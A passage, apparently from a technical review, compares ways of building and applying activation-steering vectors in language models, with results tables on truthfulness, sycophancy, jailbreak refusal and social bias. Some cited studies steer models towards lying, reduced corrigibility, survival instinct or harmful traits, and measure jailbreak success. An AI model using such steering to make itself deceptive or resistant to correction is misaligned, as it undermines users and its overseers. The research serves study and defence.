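| 20 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

At a ratio of 5, the component is useless, but the average still has a cosine of 0.37. This is far better than chance, since a random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.016. The average is still noisy, though, and most of its length would push the model in irrelevant directions.

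The ratio compares the concept with the noise in only one of 4,096 directions, so at the threshold the shared shift makes up only about 0.14% of the average squared length of a difference vector. Principal component analysis can therefore find a faint signal if it has enough pairs. By the same formula, the threshold is about 29 with 5 pairs, the low end of the range that Zou and colleagues recommend, and about 2.9 with 500.

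The sharp cut-off exists only in the limit of very large samples and dimensions. *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (2009) explains that, for any actual dataset, the probability of losing the true direction rises gradually as the noise increases. With 5 pairs, the formula is only a rough guide.

Equal noise in every direction is also a simplification, because activations vary much more along some directions than others. This helps by leaving fewer directions in which chance noise can add up, but any high-variance direction can also become the first component in place of the concept, as text length did in the weak example. More pairs reduce the chance noise but don't help when a nuisance really varies more than the concept. With a million copies of the weak example's vectors, the first component would still be text length.

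### The case for the average difference

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, give a general argument for the average. They define the best steering vector v as the one that brings negative activations closest to their positive partners, judged by the average squared distance that remains. For any dataset, that distance is

average of |d − v|² = |m − v|² + total variance of the differences

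Only the first term depends on v, and it is zero when v equals m, so the average difference is optimal by this standard. This result holds for any distribution of the differences, as long as their averages exist. It also doesn't depend on the choice of distance measure, although the principal component does.

The standard measures only distances between activations, not effects on text. A steering vector could bring the activations close together on average while missing the small part of the difference that affects the model's output. The choice of v also doesn't change the total variance of the differences, so even the best single vector may leave most individual pairs far apart.

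The objective also covers only negative examples that need to become positive. Im and Li tested the average-difference vector on questions where the unsteered model already favoured the target answer. The vector reduced the probability of that answer on all seven behaviours they studied, by 7 to 53 percentage points. For corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, the reported drop was 44 points. This is hard to reconcile with the average probability of 85.7% that they report for the whole test. Even if every other question had reached 100%, the questions already answered correctly could have made up at most a third of the test, so the direction of the effect is probably more trustworthy than its size.

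Their main experiment used Llama-7B-Chat and multiple-choice questions with two answers. They steered at layer 13 and chose a multiplier for each method from the same range, 0.5 to 3. The table gives the average probability, in per cent, of the answer that shows the behaviour. A good vector should produce a high probability when steering towards the behaviour and a low one when steering away from it. "One-boxing" is a preference for one of the two options in Newcomb's problem, a decision theory puzzle.

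| Behaviour | Average difference, towards | Average difference, away | Principal component, towards | Principal component, away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 68.9 | 13.9 | 46.7 | 24.3 |
| Corrigibility | 85.7 | 24.3 | 64.3 | 51.5 |
| One-boxing | 65.1 | 31.9 | 50.8 | 41.3 |
| Refusal | 87.5 | 23.3 | 64.5 | 63.0 |
| Self-awareness as an AI | 64.9 | 14.4 | 36.2 | 32.6 |
| Survival instinct | 61.7 | 22.1 | 54.5 | 33.7 |
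| Wealth-seeking | 63.8 | 28.2 | 53.7 | 44.2 |

The average difference performs better than the principal component in every comparison. For refusal, the gap between steering towards and steering away is 64 points with the average difference and about one point with the principal component.

However, the component they tested was probably not the one that Zou and colleagues proposed. Im and Li compute it from differences that all run from negative to positive, with no alternating signs. They say that if every pair differed by the same vector, the first component would be undefined because the differences would have no variance. That is true only if the differences are centred. The uncentred method would recover the shared vector exactly, as would alternating signs or using midpoints. If their code follows their description, it removed the concept's average shift before computing the component.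 A plot of their corrigibility data fits this explanation, since the positive and negative activations differ along a direction nearly perpendicular to the component. However, a strong source of variation unrelated to the concept could produce the same plot.

The vectors also differed in length. Im and Li scaled the principal component to length one, so with the largest multiplier it moved an activation by three units. They left the average difference at its natural length. If that was well over one unit, the average difference could move activations much further than the component could. Steering towards each of the seven behaviours with the first component of the pooled activations, also scaled to length one, gave figures within half a point of those from the first component of the differences. The simplest explanation is that neither component changed the model's behaviour very much.

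The table is good evidence that average differences work and that centring same-sign differences is a mistake, but weak evidence about how principal components perform when computed properly and applied at the same strength. The average is still mathematically preferable whenever labels are available, but its real advantage may be smaller than the 21 points reported for corrigibility.

Their tests with written answers gave a less clear result. GPT-4 scored how well each answer matched the behaviour, and Im and Li compared the scores after adding and subtracting each vector. The average difference produced the largest change on four behaviours. On the other three, a vector from a classifier they had trained to separate positive from negative activations worked best. The two vectors are related, because if the classifier's weights all start at zero, the first training step moves them exactly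 in the direction of the average difference, though later steps can change that direction.

### Choosing a component by class separation

When the first component captures a nuisance, the concept may appear in a later one. In the weak example, the second component is exactly the concept. A researcher with labels can use them to look for the concept's component instead of automatically taking the first.

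Srivastav (2026) did this in *Steering the Language Axis* to control which language a model writes in. The data were parallel sentences from United Nations documents, with 20,000 pairs for the smaller models and 10,000 for the larger ones. For each layer, Srivastav pooled the activations at the last token of every sentence, centred them and kept the first 150 principal components. Because the pool contained both languages, centring didn't remove the difference between them. Srivastav then calculated each component's Cohen's d, the distance between the two languages' averages divided by the typical spread within a language. The component with the largest value became the steering vector, with its sign set so that positive meant the target language.

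This choice favours components that separate the two languages cleanly over those that explain more variance. If the languages' means are two units apart on a component and each language has a standard deviation of 0.5, Cohen's d is 4. On a component where the means are five units apart and the standard deviations are 10, Cohen's d is only 0.5, even though that component explains far more variance.

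The resulting vectors worked in seven models from four families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. In one test on Qwen 3.5-2B, steering from English to Chinese produced text that was 99.4% Chinese characters. A random vector of the same length produced 2.7%, so the effect depended on the vector's direction and wasn't just a result of disturbing the model.

Srivastav also compared these vectors with average differences in Qwen 3.5-2B, making both change the activations by the same amount. This avoids the unequal lengths in Im and Li's comparison. From English to Chinese, the selected component succeeded in 24.5% of cases and the average difference in 11.2%. From Chinese to English, the figures were 47.5% and 25.2%.

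This doesn't contradict Im and Li's theorem, which concerns distances between activations, not the language of the output. The average difference includes everything that differs consistently between the two sets of sentences. Part of its length may come from differences that matter little for choosing a language, such as the form of the final punctuation mark. A single well-chosen component may be less affected by such differences. Srivastav warns against generalising from one model and one pair of languages. The component was also chosen from 150 using labels, so the result doesn't show that the first component would have worked as well.

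Language is also one of the broadest properties text can have, and prompting already controls it well. An instruction to write in Chinese succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 90% for the selected component at a chosen setting and 95% for both together. On 200 school science questions, moderate steering made the model reason in Chinese 98% of the time and reduced its accuracy from 92.0% to 80.5%. Most of the loss came from answers in an invalid format, and 92.5% of the valid answers were correct.

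### Projecting the average onto several components

Another approach keeps the average difference but removes the parts of it that lie outside the leading components. If w₁ to wₖ are the first k components, the projected vector is

v = Pₖ(m) = (w₁·m)w₁ + (w₂·m)w₂ + … + (wₖ·m)wₖ

The idea is that the leading components cover the region where activations normally lie. Anything outside that region may be noise, or may push the model into states it never reaches on its own and make it produce nonsense.

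Projecting m onto the first k components removes everything outside their span, whether it is noise or part of the concept. If 36% of m's squared length lies in that span, the projected vector has 60% of m's length, since 0.6² is 0.36, and its cosine with m is also 0.6. Increasing the steering strength can restore the length but not the missing directions.

The earlier noise model illustrates the trade-off. At a ratio of 20, the average difference from 128 pairs has a cosine of 0.62 with the true direction. Suppose we project it onto 256 components computed from separate texts. These cover one-sixteenth of the 4,096 dimensions, so they keep only one-sixteenth of the noise. The cosine rises to 0.95 if the components contain the whole concept, but falls to 0.53 if they contain only 36% of its squared length. Projection improves the cosine only when they contain more than about 47%.

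Chia, Wong and Pan (2026), in *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction*, tested how many components to keep. They wanted to steer models towards several harmful traits at once, such as minimising a user's distress, to study the resulting conversations and develop protections. They computed an average-difference vector for each trait and found the leading principal components of the model's activations on 500 prompts, some related to the traits and some general. Then they projected the vectors onto between 4 and 256 of those components. The components come from ordinary activations, not from the contrast pairs, so they reflect what varies most between prompts.

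The table shows their results at a steering strength of 1. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and a higher trait score means the output shows more of the harmful traits.

| Components kept | Llama-3.1-8B, traits | Llama-3.1-8B, coherence | Qwen2.5-1.5B, traits | Qwen2.5-1.5B, coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 15.2 | 90.2 | 9.2 | 89.4 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 89.3 | 10.3 | 86.0 |
| 8 | 11.4 | 89.5 | 19.2 | 79.8 |
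| 16 | 14.1 | 89.0 | 22.7 | 76.0 |
| 32 | 15.0 | 89.6 | 28.0 | 74.0 |
| 64 | 18.8 | 89.2 | 40.2 | 61.0 |
| 128 | 25.8 | 86.2 | 42.6 | 49.7 |
| 256 | 31.0 | 83.5 | 48.7 | 41.9 |
| All (no projection) | 42.5 | 4.8 | 34.0 | 9.1 |

In Llama, steering with up to 32 components had little or no effect. The apparent drop below the unsteered score is probably noise, because when Chia and colleagues set the strength to zero, which should leave the model unchanged, the trait score was between 10.6 and 11.4, about four points below their figure for no steering. The larger Qwen3-14B also needed 64 components before its score rose above the unsteered one, while the small Qwen model responded to steering with only eight.

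Keeping fewer components also shortens the vector, which weakens the steering, but tests at other strengths suggest that this doesn't fully explain the low scores. Among the Llama settings with a coherence of about 70, the trait score rose from 22.6 with 8 components to 26.9 with 16, 33.5 with 32 and 43.6 with 128. Much of what distinguishes these traits evidently lies outside the few directions along which Llama's activations vary most.

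Without projection, both models produced gibberish, so their trait scores in the last row mean little. But Chia and colleagues tested no strength between 0 and 1. The full vectors might also have kept the text coherent at a lower strength, so the sweep can't show whether projection works better than lowering the strength.

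## Applying the vector: operation, layer and strength

A researcher who has a vector must still choose how to apply it to the activations, at which layers, and how strongly. Bad choices can make a good vector look useless, so some reported steering failures may have little to do with the vector.

### Three operations

Zou and colleagues use three operations. Here h is an activation, v the concept vector and α the steering strength:

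- Adding: h′ = h + αv. A negative α subtracts the vector.
- Adding by sign: h′ = h + α·sign(h·v)·v, where the sign is +1 or −1.
- Projecting out: h′ = h − (h·v / |v|²)v, which removes everything h has along v.

If v = (1, 0), only the first coordinate measures the concept. The table shows what each operation does, with α = 1, to h = (2, 1) and to an activation on the opposite side, (−2, 1).

| Activation | Add | Subtract | Add by sign | Project out |
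|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (−2, 1) | (−1, 1) | (−3, 1) | (−3, 1) | (0, 1) |

Adding the vector is suited to inducing a property, because it moves every activation towards the concept, including those that had none of it. Projecting the vector out can only remove the property, and it removes exactly as much as each activation contains. Subtracting the vector takes the same amount from every activation, so it may leave some of the property in one text and push another towards the opposite. Subtraction is useful when the opposite is the goal, as when Zou and colleagues made a model lie by subtracting an honesty vector.

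Adding by sign strengthens whatever the activation already represents. Zou and colleagues used it to make Vicuna-13B better at refusing harmful requests. They chose it because adding a harmfulness vector regardless of sign could make the model treat every request as harmful. They tested 500 new requests, half of them harmful, with and without two kinds of jailbreak (text designed to get past a model's safety training). Each cell gives the percentage of harmless requests the model followed, then the percentage of harmful ones it refused.

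| Operation | No jailbreak | Handwritten jailbreak | Computer-generated jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 / 99 | 98 / 65 | 98 / 16 |
| Adding | 86 / 99 | 95 / 78 | 92 / 81 |
| Adding by sign | 88 / 99 | 96 / 84 | 92 / 83 |

In every cell, adding by sign does at least as well as plain adding, but never by more than six points. With 250 requests of each kind, a two-point gap is only five requests. Most of the improvement comes from the vector, whichever way it is applied.

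Adding by sign and projecting out both treat zero as the neutral point. If ordinary activations had first coordinates between 4 and 6, the sign would always be positive, and projecting out would set every first coordinate to zero, far below the ordinary range. Subtracting the average activation before either operation would avoid this.

Projecting out a direction also tests whether the model relies on it. In LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, Zou and colleagues compared several ways of computing a vector for how pleasant a situation is. A vector from a trained classifier gave the most accurate readings, but adding or subtracting it hardly changed the model's text. The difference between the activations for "Love" and "Hate" worked for both reading and steering, but projecting it out barely reduced accuracy, so the same information was evidently available along other directions. The first principal component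 did well in all three tests (reading, steering and projecting out), and the average difference did best overall.

### Vectors and adapters that depend on the input

Adding a fixed vector makes the same change whatever the input. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) expresses this in terms of the model's weights. Many steps in a transformer compute Wh + b, where h is the input to that step, W is a matrix of weights and b is a fixed list of numbers. Adding αv is the same as replacing b with b + αv, whereas changing W by ΔW would add ΔW·h, which varies with the input. Adding by sign responds only to the sign of the input's projection onto the vector, and projecting out varies how much is subtracted but not the direction. If honesty requires different changes in different contexts, a single vector can only be a compromise between them.

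Zou and colleagues' contrast vectors avoid this. The model processes the input once with "Give a truthful answer" and once with "Give an untruthful answer", and the difference between the activations becomes the vector for that input. In the 7-billion-parameter model, Zou and colleagues applied it at every third layer from layer 8, with a strength of 0.25. A change at one layer alters the activations at later ones, so they started at layer 8 and recomputed the difference at each layer they changed.

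The extra runs more than triple the computation. To avoid them, Zou and colleagues trained adapters, which are small matrices of extra weights, and kept the original weights frozen. The training target for each input was the original model's activation plus five times the contrast vector. After 40–80 training steps, the adapters reproduced much of the effect without the extra runs. Merging the adapters into the model changes its weights, so the method is then no longer steering in the strict sense.

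The table gives the accuracy on TruthfulQA under standard scoring, in per cent.

| Method | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.0 | 35.9 |
| Fixed difference between the two instructions | 33.7 | 38.8 |
| First principal component | 34.1 | 42.4 |
| Trained adapters | 42.3 | 47.5 |
| Contrast vectors | 47.9 | 54.0 |

Zou and colleagues found that asking the model to be more truthful didn't raise its accuracy, so the instruction alone doesn't explain the gain. But the contrast vectors, unlike the principal component, come from the test questions themselves. Testing a fixed average over similar questions would have shown how much of the gain depends on adapting to each one. The adapters' training target also gave the principal component a weight of zero, so their success isn't evidence for or against using principal components.

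Adapters can also change behaviour over a long task. One set of text-based games scores players on reward, power-seeking and immorality. Adapters trained to reduce the last two lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's immorality score from 100.2 to 93.5 and its power score from 106.2 to 100.0, while its reward barely changed, from 19.5 to 19.4.

### Measuring strength against the activation's length

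The effect of a strength of 2 depends on the length of the vector and the length of the activations it changes. Adding (1, 0) to (2, 1) turns the activation by about 8 degrees, but adding it to (20, 10), which points the same way, turns it by only about 1 degree. The angle matters because each later layer rescales the activation to a standard length before using it.

Activation lengths vary with the layer and the model. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports that they grow with model size, and therefore sets the strength as a fraction c of the activation's length:

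h′ = h + c|h|·v/|v|

With c = 0.5, (2, 1) becomes about (3.1, 1) and (20, 10) becomes about (31, 10), so both turn by the same angle. Xenos and colleagues use each token's own activation length in this formula, while *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) divides the length of the added vector by the typical activation length at that layer.

A steering step as long as the activation itself is usually far too large. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) steered a model that handles images and text, using the average difference between its activations for frightening and neutral scenes. Across three layers, the activations had average lengths of about 244 to 391, but the difference vectors had lengths of only 33 to 59. Setting c to 1 would have moved the activations about seven times as far as that difference. The study used the length of the difference vector as its unit instead, to avoid nonsensical output.

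Some methods also constrain the resulting activation. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compares six operations, including ones that restore the activation's original length after steering and ones that give every token the same concept score.

### Why too much strength damages the text

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses the effect of strength in a simplified model steered with average differences. It assumes that the model has learned its training data perfectly and that each concept is a separate set of words. In that model, steering at strength α multiplies the probability of each token z by exp(αM(z)) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. M(z) measures how much more likely the token is after the positive examples than after the negative ones.

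Suppose we steer towards joy, with M equal to 1 for "happy", 3 for "ecstatic" and 0 for every other token. The probabilities change as follows:

| Strength | "happy" | "ecstatic" | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.1% | 90% |
| 1 | 23% | 2% | 75% |
| 2 | 36% | 20% | 44% |
| 3 | 18% | 74% | 8% |
| 4 | 3% | 96% | 0.5% |

At a strength of 2, the text is joyful but still includes other words. At 4, it is mostly "ecstatic" repeated. A token's probability rises only while its M is above the current average, and that average rises with the strength. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probabilities of most tokens therefore rise, peak and fall, while those of the tokens with the highest M keep rising. Tokens outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than those in it.

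They also calculate how much steering harms the model's general ability to predict text, measured by cross-entropy, which is higher when the model gives the actual next token a lower probability. When the steering strength α is near zero, the increase in cross-entropy is proportional to α², so doubling a small α roughly quadruples the increase. They conclude that steering always makes general performance worse, which is true of predicting ordinary text, but a steered model can still do better at the task it was steered for, as the TruthfulQA results show.

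In a real transformer, very strong steering makes the output independent of the prompt because the model rescales activations between layers. Rescaled to length 1, the unsteered activation (2, 1) becomes about (0.89, 0.45). Adding 10 times v gives (12, 1), which rescales to (1.00, 0.08), and adding 100 times v gives (1.00, 0.01) after rescaling. The second coordinate, which holds everything in the activation except the concept, shrinks almost to zero.

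Tests on eleven models broadly fit the theory. At a strength of 200, the most probable next tokens for joy included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". The share of outputs showing the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve, though at some strengths punctuation dominated and the output degenerated. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the strength at which the text breaks down, then choosing the lower strength that expresses the concept most while keeping the loss of quality within a set limit. The peaks also occur at different strengths for different prompts, so no single strength is best for all of them.

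Xu, Wu and colleagues offer another explanation, that strong steering pushes activations out of the region where they normally lie. They compared pairs of answers with opposite properties in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. As strength increased, the preference for the target answer first rose linearly and then levelled off, while the combined probability of the two answers fell. Retraining some of the weights or adding adapters gave similar curves, so the trade-off isn't specific to fixed vectors. The explanation fits the curves well, but the researchers assumed that the region exists and didn't measure its shape.

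The useful range of strengths can be narrow. *Steerable by Design* (2026) used average differences to steer a version of Pythia-2.8B. Raising the strength from 0.2 to 0.4 increased the score for expressing the concept from 0.50 to 0.82, but reduced a combined score for fluency and following the instruction from 1.01 to 0.25. At a strength of 4, the combined score was 0.04, while the concept score was still rising because the judge recognised the concept in gibberish. *From Stories to Features* (2026) found the same trade-off, and in *What Can We Actually Steer?* steered text averaged 49.3 for coherence, against about 88 for prompting. Tests that score only the concept will therefore favour strengths that are too high.

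### Scaling activations along principal components

Principal components can also determine which parts of an activation to scale up or down, without adding a vector. In *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) wanted a single setting that could make a model more or less sycophantic, with each increase having a predictable effect.

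The 200 prompt pairs come from multiple-choice questions. In both prompts of a pair, the user suggests an answer and the text ends with "Answer: (A)". In the sycophantic prompt, A is the wrong answer the user suggested. In the honest prompt, the options are rearranged so that A is the answer the model gives without a suggestion, and the user suggests B. The final words match, but the prompts differ in two ways, because the sycophantic answer both agrees with the user and contradicts the answer the model gives without a suggestion.

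Chen and colleagues subtracted the honest activation from the sycophantic one in each pair, centred the differences, and kept the first 100 or 150 principal components. When the model runs, they subtract the average difference μ from each activation and split the rest into a part p that lies along these components and a remainder r. The new activation is

h′ = μ + β²p + βr

Setting β to 1 changes nothing. If μ is zero and the only component is (1, 0), then β = 1.5 turns (2, 1) into (4.5, 1.5), and β = 0.5 turns it into (0.5, 0.5). With β = 1.5, (−2, 1) becomes (−4.5, 1.5), so the method enlarges positive and negative values along a component equally.

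Chen and colleagues don't claim to know why this should make a model more honest, but their measurements suggest a possible reason. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the components accounted for an average of 54% of the squared length of honest activations and 46% for sycophantic ones. The gap was about four percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. A higher β increases the components' share, which makes any activation more like the honest ones in that respect.

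They tested the three models on disputed claims about language tasks, feedback on users' preferences, and mathematics problems. The table shows the largest change each method achieved in either direction, in percentage points averaged over the nine combinations of model and test. The last column is the rank correlation between the setting and the result, which is 1 if every increase in the setting has the intended effect.

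| Method | Honesty raised | Honesty lowered | Sycophancy lowered | Sycophancy raised | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the average difference | 8.2 | 15.5 | 13.2 | 11.4 | −0.12 |
| Examples in the prompt | 11.7 | 6.3 | 13.4 | 5.0 | 0.46 |
| Scaling along components | 13.5 | 18.0 | 15.4 | 14.5 | 0.92 |

Chen and colleagues emphasise an average change of 15.4 points, against 8.7 for four rival methods. Addition alone averages about 12.1, so the gap there is smaller. The difference in predictability is larger, though the strengths they tried for addition may have been a poor choice. On the feedback test, the strongest positive addition cut Gemma's honest answers from 75.0% to 0.9%, and more than half of its answers were neither honest nor sycophantic. On the disputed claims, Qwen's honesty stayed between 23% and 27% across the whole range of strengths.

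Scaling is also sensitive to its settings. Replacing β² with β^1.5 reduced the rank correlation from 0.92 to 0.32, using a different layer reduced it to 0.18, and using a different number of components reduced it to 0.09. The exponents may therefore be specific to these tests. However, on two further tests with free-form answers, the average correlation was 0.94, and Qwen's honesty rose from 57.9% to 87.0% on one of them, though each combination had only 30 examples. The components also contained more than sycophancy, as some were associated with words such as "reasoning" and "fact" at one end and fragments of code at the other.

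### Steering as a search problem

*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that many reported failures of steering occur because researchers tried too few settings. Researchers often test every concept at the same layer, or with a few standard strengths, so a concept that steers badly may steer better at a setting nobody tried. This criticism applies to much of the evidence on principal components, including Im and Li's comparison, which used layer 13 throughout.

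The experiments covered 20 concepts, including evil, humour and an obsession with the Golden Gate Bridge, in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each concept, GPT-5 wrote five pairs of contrasting prompts and 100 questions, which gave 500 difference vectors per layer. The steering vector was the average difference over the model's answers, not a principal component. Another model scored the steered text from 0 to 100 for the concept and for coherence, and the overall score was the average of the two.

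The possible settings were every layer combined with nine strengths from 0.5 to 4.5, which gives more than 700 combinations for Llama. An optimiser tried 50 of them, using earlier results to choose each new one. The best settings varied widely. On Llama, a professional tone worked best at layer 5 with a strength of 1, while references to charts and graphs worked best at layer 45 with a strength of 3.

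Measuring alignment requires no steering and can narrow the search for a layer. Robertson and colleagues take the difference vectors at the last token of the prompt, scale them to length one, and average the cosine similarity over all pairs. A high value means that the vectors from different prompts and questions point in similar directions at that layer. Braun and colleagues had already linked this similarity to steering quality, but at a fixed layer.

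Limiting the search to the 15 layers with the highest alignment cut the average number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best score found by 39.8%, from 13.7 to 8.2. The best score itself changed by only 0.16 points on average, so an easier target doesn't explain the faster search. The restriction noticeably lowered the best score in 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by 10.8 points in the worst case. In most of these 8, alignment peaked at one layer at the end of the prompt and at a different layer during the answer. Including the best layers by both measures halved the number of failures.

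The results partly support the argument. On Gemma 3 27B, tuned steering scored higher than the average of five prompts for 10 of the 20 concepts. But the optimiser chose its settings on the same 100 questions that produced the final scores, which favours steering. The scoring is also lenient, because perfectly coherent text with no trace of the concept gets 50. Even after the full search, the best score for evil was only 59.9 on Llama and 55.3 on Gemma 2 2B. The scores also don't measure spillover, so a vector for empathy that also made the text warmer would lose no points.

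### When a concept's direction changes with the context

To explain why some concepts remain difficult, Robertson and colleagues measure how far a concept's direction turns from one question to another. They call this granularity:

granularity = average similarity between differences from the same question / average similarity between all differences

Suppose the five prompt pairs all give the same direction for any one question, but half the questions give one direction and half give another 60 degrees away. The numerator is 1 and the denominator is about 0.75, so granularity is about 1.33. The average vector is 30 degrees from both directions. If the directions were 90 degrees apart, granularity would be about 2 and the average would be 45 degrees from each.

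On Gemma 3 27B, granularity ranged from 0.73 for making up facts to 1.18 for constantly mentioning books and news media. Values below 1 are possible because differences from the same question always come from different prompt pairs, while a fifth of the comparisons between questions share a pair. A low value can therefore mean that the concept is stable or that the wording of the prompts matters a lot. Granularity also doesn't reliably measure how specific a concept is, despite its name. For example, a habit of mentioning encryption had the second-lowest value on this model, well below humour and evil.

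Concepts with higher granularity took more trials to reach 95% of their best score (r = 0.44) and had lower best scores (r = −0.46). These correlations mean that granularity accounts for only 19% of the variation in the number of trials and 21% of the variation in the best score. The 60 data points come from the same 20 concepts in three models, so they aren't independent. Granularity can help flag concepts that may be hard to steer before steering begins, but it predicts the results too weakly to justify ruling a concept out.

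Robertson and colleagues also found that, on average, 42% of the variation in direction came from the question, 16% from the prompt pair and 42% from particular combinations of the two. They then tried several ways of improving the vector for eight concepts on Gemma 3 27B. Giving more weight to the more consistent prompts raised the score by 0.1 points, and dropping the least consistent prompt lowered it by 0.7.

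In another attempt, the researchers in effect used principal component analysis. They averaged the differences for each question, centred these averages, and steered along the direction in which the averages varied most. The score fell by 18.8 points. This direction was nearly perpendicular to the average difference (cosine similarity 0.04 to 0.12). The text became more coherent, but steering along this direction seemed unable to induce the target behaviour at all. As with same-sign differences, centring had removed the shared shift.

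## How well bias can be steered

Steering can make a language model give fewer stereotyped answers. In the most detailed tests with principal components, accuracy on questions about social groups rose by an average of about 3 to 16 percentage points, most in the model that was least accurate before steering. These gains are hard to interpret because some bias scores also improve when a model becomes more hesitant or loses track of gender altogether.

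### An early experiment with racial bias

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou and colleagues took the first principal component of activation differences on StereoSet, a dataset that contrasts stereotyped sentences with less stereotyped ones, and used it as a vector for racial bias. Subtracting this vector from the activations of LLaMA-2-Chat also made the model's answers about gender and occupation less biased. They concluded that the model represents different biases in a shared way. However, a vector that only made the model more cautious about any social group would have the same effect.

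They also asked the model to describe a patient with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. Without steering, 97% of the descriptions were of women and 60% were of Black women. Subtracting the vector reduced these figures to 55% and 13%. It isn't obvious how far they should have fallen, because sarcoidosis is especially common among Black women in the United States. Matching their share of the general population would understate their share of patients.

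### Vectors tuned on BBQ

In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique and colleagues also used the first principal component of activation differences, but they computed a separate vector for each of nine kinds of bias, including age, disability and religion. They tested Mistral 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on BBQ, the set of questions about social groups that always offers an "unknown" option. In one question, police stop a speeding car with David Li and Timothy Schneider in it, and the model has to say who was driving. Llama answered "David Li" without steering, but when steered it chose "Can't answer", which is correct because the text doesn't say.

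The two prompts in each contrast pair had the same question or writing task but opposite instructions, such as to be extremely "inclusive" or extremely "bigoted". For each kind of bias, an optimiser tried 50 combinations of instruction, word pair, tasks, number of contrast pairs and steering strength to maximise accuracy on BBQ. Siddique and colleagues steered only the middle layers, where the vectors for related biases, such as race and nationality, were most similar. They also tested the average of the nine vectors, which they call an ensemble.

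The table gives accuracy in per cent. The BBQ figures are averages over the nine categories, with each single vector tested on its own category. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and its single-vector figures are averages over the nine vectors.

| Model | BBQ, no steering | BBQ, single vector | BBQ, ensemble | MMLU, no steering | MMLU, single vector | MMLU, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
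| Mistral | 52.0 | 64.2 | 67.7 | 50.3 | 42.8 | 46.6 |
| Llama | 71.2 | 76.0 | 76.4 | 52.9 | 56.0 | 58.1 |
| Qwen | 80.6 | 83.8 | 83.2 | 66.7 | 66.8 | 66.9 |

The single vectors improved every category in every model, by 1.5 points (appearance, in Qwen) to 16.9 points (nationality, in Mistral). The ensemble did clearly better than the single vectors only in Mistral.

The effect of steering on general ability depended on the model. Mistral lost 7.5 points on MMLU with single vectors and 3.7 with the ensemble. Qwen hardly changed, and Llama gained 5.2 points with the ensemble. A vector for inclusiveness has no obvious way to add knowledge, so Llama may have followed the answer format better. If so, that may also explain part of its gain on BBQ.

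The optimiser never used BBQ's questions that combine race with gender or with socioeconomic status. On these, the ensemble and five of the nine single vectors beat the unsteered model in all six combinations of model and question type. But the vectors weren't very specific. In Mistral, the disability vector did better on questions about race and gender (71.7%) than the race vector (68.4%) or the gender vector (70.8%). This isn't surprising, because the contrast pairs used general words such as "prejudiced". The vectors may represent something that helps in every BBQ category, such as an aversion to prejudice or a reluctance to guess.

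Computing one vector from the pooled contrast pairs for all nine biases worked much worse than averaging nine separate vectors. On all of BBQ, the pooled vector cut Mistral's accuracy from 53.6% to 40.5% and Llama's from 75.9% to 69.5%. Siddique and colleagues suggest that overly general datasets fail to capture distinct patterns. Another possible explanation is that the pool combined several sets of instructions and word pairs, so the first principal component may have captured differences in wording rather than the bias.

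The version published in March 2026 drops the ensemble from its title and abstract. In it, Siddique and colleagues tune eight vectors on a training subset of BBQ and compare them with prompting, fine-tuning and Self-Debias, a method that relies on the model's own ability to recognise bias. The vectors beat fine-tuning in 12 of 17 evaluations and changed MMLU scores less than the other methods did. The average improvement was 12.8% on BBQ, 8.3% on a second bias test, CLEAR-Bias, and 1% on StereoSet. The three tests use different scales, but the small gain on StereoSet suggests that much of the benefit is specific to questions like those in BBQ.

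### Removing a gender direction

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, used a weighted average difference instead of a principal component. Their method needs no human labels because it groups sentences by the model's own predictions. They asked a model which gender each sentence indicated, then subtracted the total probability of male words (such as "he" and "man") as the next token from that of female words. Sentences scoring above 0.05 went into the female group, those below −0.05 went into the male group, and the rest counted as neutral.

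They then subtracted the average neutral activation from all other activations and averaged each group, giving more weight to sentences with a larger gap in probability. Suppose two sentences in the female group have gaps of 0.9 and 0.1, and their activations relative to neutral are (4, 0) and (0, 2). The plain average is (2, 1), but the weighted average is (3.6, 0.2), so the sentence with the smaller gap contributes little. Finally, they scaled the weighted female and male averages to length one and subtracted the male average from the female one to get the steering vector.

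To reduce bias, Cyberey and colleagues projected this vector out of the activations at one layer. Their bias score is the root mean square of the probability gaps, so it is 0 if the model always gives female and male words equal probability, and 1 if it is always certain of one or the other. For comparison, they also projected out a plain average difference.

| Model | No steering | Average difference | Weighted average difference |
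|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Qwen-1.8B | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.37 |

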